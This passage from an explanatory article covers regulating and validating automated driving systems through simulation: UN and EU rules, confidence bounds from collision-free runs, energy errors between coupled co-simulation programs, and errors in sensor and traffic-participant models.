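Countries approved a parallel set of rules under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country must then start its own process for adopting the rules and can decline if it gives written reasons. The vote therefore didn't change US law.

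The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers have to provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the parallel draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements.

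The UN approach may give simulation a larger role in the authority's own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, which would let assessors run confirmatory tests of the manufacturer's claims in simulation if the scenarios are within the toolchain's scope. But if an assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, an error in it could affect both the original claim and the test meant to check it. A track test would avoid that problem.

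Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on the subject still had to settle how to define levels of credibility, how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, and what qualifications the authorities need.

### What 10,000 runs without a collision can show

The limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the robot arm's clean record also applies to 10,000 simulated drives without a collision. If each drive has a probability $p$ of ending in a collision, the chance of no collision in $n$ independent drives is $(1-p)^n$. To get the upper limit at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

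$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At higher values of $p$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

As with the arm, the limit covers only the simulated rate. The real rate can be higher by as much as the difference between the two distributions of outcomes:

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outcomes in simulation and in reality. Collisions are one such set, so their probability differs between the two by at most $d$. More simulated drives reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$ but don't change $d$.

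Suppose 1% of real drives take place in low sun on a wet road, and the simulator can't produce the glare. It represents the other 99% perfectly. If $q$ is the collision rate in the glare, the real rate is

$$p_{\text{real}} = 0.99\,p_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,q$$

Simulation can't tell us anything about $q$, so the upper limit has to allow for a collision on every drive in the glare:

| Simulated drives without a collision | Limit on the simulated rate | Limit on the real rate |
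|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 103 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 | 100.3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 in 10,000 | 100.03 in 10,000 |

If just 5% of such drives ended in a crash, they would add 5 collisions per 10,000 drives, which is more than the limit from the first 10,000 simulated drives.

Real tests in the missing conditions help much more. If the manufacturer completes 300 real drives in the glare without a collision, $q$ is below about 1% at 95% confidence. The glare then adds at most 1 collision per 10,000 drives. Adding the limit from the 10,000 simulated drives puts the real collision rate below about 4 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 ordinary drives to encounter the glare 300 times by chance.

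This calculation works because the manufacturer knows what the simulator lacks and how often it occurs. Usually $d$ is unknown, and measuring it for collisions would require the real collision rate, which is what the manufacturer was trying to find. Agreement between simulated and real braking distances is some evidence that the simulator models braking well, but it doesn't put an upper limit on $d$, because a car that brakes correctly in simulation can still fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

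### Energy lost or gained between coupled simulators

A vehicle simulator often consists of several programs, such as one each for the tyres, drivetrain and body. The programs may come from different suppliers that want to keep their models secret. They run separately and exchange forces and speeds at intervals, an arrangement engineers call co-simulation. In *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations*, Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2016) use an energy account to find errors in this exchange.

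Between exchanges, each program has to guess what the others are doing, and it often assumes that their last values stay constant. Suppose a suspension program sends the body program a force $f$ and receives the body's speed $v$. During one interval, the body program uses the old force to compute a new speed, so by the end it receives power of $f_{\text{old}}\,v_{\text{new}}$. The suspension program uses the old speed to compute a new force, so it supplies $f_{\text{new}}\,v_{\text{old}}$. The two should be equal, but usually they differ by

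$$\delta P = f_{\text{old}}\,v_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{new}}\,v_{\text{old}} = f_{\text{old}}\,\Delta v - v_{\text{old}}\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta v$ and $\Delta f$ are the changes during the interval. Multiplying $\delta P$ by the length of the interval, $\Delta t$, gives an estimate of the energy that the exchange created or destroyed, $\delta E$. Since $\Delta v$ and $\Delta f$ are themselves roughly proportional to $\Delta t$, halving the interval cuts the false energy per exchange to about a quarter. There are then twice as many exchanges, so the total over a run falls by about half.

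This error can arise even if each program solves its own part perfectly. If one program simulates the 1 kg mass from the earlier spring example and another simulates the spring, and they exchange values every 0.01 seconds, the result is identical to explicit Euler, and the energy grows by 1% at every exchange.

In the first interval, the estimate gives 0.01 joules, twice the 0.005 joules that the mass gained. It is too high because it applies the mismatch's final value to the whole interval, although the mismatch grows from zero. Sadjina and colleagues accept this approximation because they often can't see what the programs do between exchanges. It is accurate enough for adjusting the interval but not for an exact energy account.

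To set the interval, they first compare the false energy with a tolerance. For a single connection, the error indicator is

$$\epsilon = \frac{|\delta E|}{r\,(E_0 + |E|)}$$

where $E$ is the energy passed during the interval, $E_0$ is a typical energy for the system and $r$ is the tolerance. With the settings in their test, the next interval is

$$\Delta t_{\text{next}} = 0.8\;\epsilon_{\text{now}}^{-0.35}\;\epsilon_{\text{previous}}^{\,0.2}\;\Delta t$$

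If the indicator stays at 0.1, the interval grows by 13%. If it jumps from 0.1 to 10, the interval shrinks to 23% of its length. Separate limits keep the interval between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds and stop it from changing too abruptly.

This method never repeats an interval, unlike CENIC, which rejects a step when the error is too large. It therefore suits commercial programs that can't return to an earlier point in the simulation and tests that include real hardware. But any false energy from an interval that was too long stays in the simulation.

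Sadjina and colleagues tested the method on one corner of a simulated car, with a 400 kg body and a 40 kg wheel. The road suddenly rose by 10 cm, which stored 750 joules in the tyre. They divided the model between two programs in two ways and measured the total false energy:

| Program that computes the suspension | Fixed interval of 1 ms | Variable interval, averaging 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel program | 6.4 J | 1.6 J |
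| The body program | 23 J | 1.6 J |

With a fixed interval, moving the suspension to the body program more than tripled the false energy, although the modelled car was the same. It also made the simulation less stable, lowering the interval at which it became unstable from about 58.5 milliseconds to about 11.3.

The method works only if the exchanged values multiply to give power, such as force and speed or voltage and current. Sadjina and colleagues acknowledged that most models didn't exchange such pairs at the time. They also tested it only on this simple model. A follow-up paper, *Energy Conservation and Coupling Error Reduction in Non-Iterative Co-Simulations* (2016), tries to cancel most of the false energy directly instead of only adjusting the interval.

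A small $\delta E$ is evidence that the programs exchange energy correctly. But as with the floor whose friction was too high, it doesn't show that the tyre has the right grip.

### Errors in simulated sensors and road users

The 6.4 joules in the first test were less than 1% of the stored energy and would lift the car's body by 1.6 millimetres. An error in the sensor model can matter far more for a vehicle that has to avoid a pedestrian.

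Suppose a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33 metres, just in front of a pedestrian. If the simulator wrongly removed 1% of the car's kinetic energy, the real car would need about 0.3 metres more to stop and would hit the pedestrian at 2 m/s. If the simulated camera detected the pedestrian half a second earlier than a real one would, the real car would need another 10 metres and would hit the pedestrian at 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. An energy account could find the first error but not the second, because the camera only sends images to the driving software, and the simulated car's motion obeys the laws of physics whether the detection is early or on time.

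The EU regulation treats missed and false detections as safety hazards, and it lists radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and camera models among the parts a manufacturer may validate. It suggests the detection rate as one metric, but simulated and real detection rates can match while the consequences differ greatly. For example, a camera that takes 20 images per second might miss a pedestrian in 5% of them. An isolated miss delays detection by a twentieth of a second, but a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres during 20 misses in a row. The regulation also suggests comparing how events unfold over time, such as when the vehicle starts to brake, which would reveal this difference.

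Some tests connect a real vehicle to simulated traffic, which avoids errors from modeling its brakes and steering. But if the simulator feeds artificial signals to the sensors, the vehicle's detection of other road users still depends on the sensor model.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to validate because they react to the automated vehicle. Replaying recorded traffic avoids having to model drivers, but recorded cars can't react. If the automated car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, a recorded car behind may drive into it, where a real driver might have slowed down. The opposite error is worse for a safety claim. If a driver in the recording braked to let the original car merge, the recorded car will brake for the automated car too, even if the automated car merges much more aggressively.

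Simulated drivers can react, but they may be more considerate than real ones. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when another car cuts in at 20 m/s. The automated car starts braking after half a second, at 6 m/s². It gets 4.6 metres closer before the speeds match, so it avoids a collision if the gap was 5 metres but not if it was 4. If simulated drivers always leave at least 5 metres, 10,000 runs produce no collisions. If 1 in 100 real drivers leaves only 4 metres, the automated car would hit about 100 cars in 10,000 real cut-ins, at a relative speed of about 2.6 m/s. The vehicle physics is correct in every run, so to find the error the manufacturer would have to compare the gaps that simulated drivers leave with measurements from real roads.

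The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to look for such errors after approval. They must report serious collisions without delay, report newly identified scenarios that affect safety, and show each year that the system's record on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before launch. These reports can reveal conditions that the simulator lacks, but only after vehicles on public roads have encountered them.
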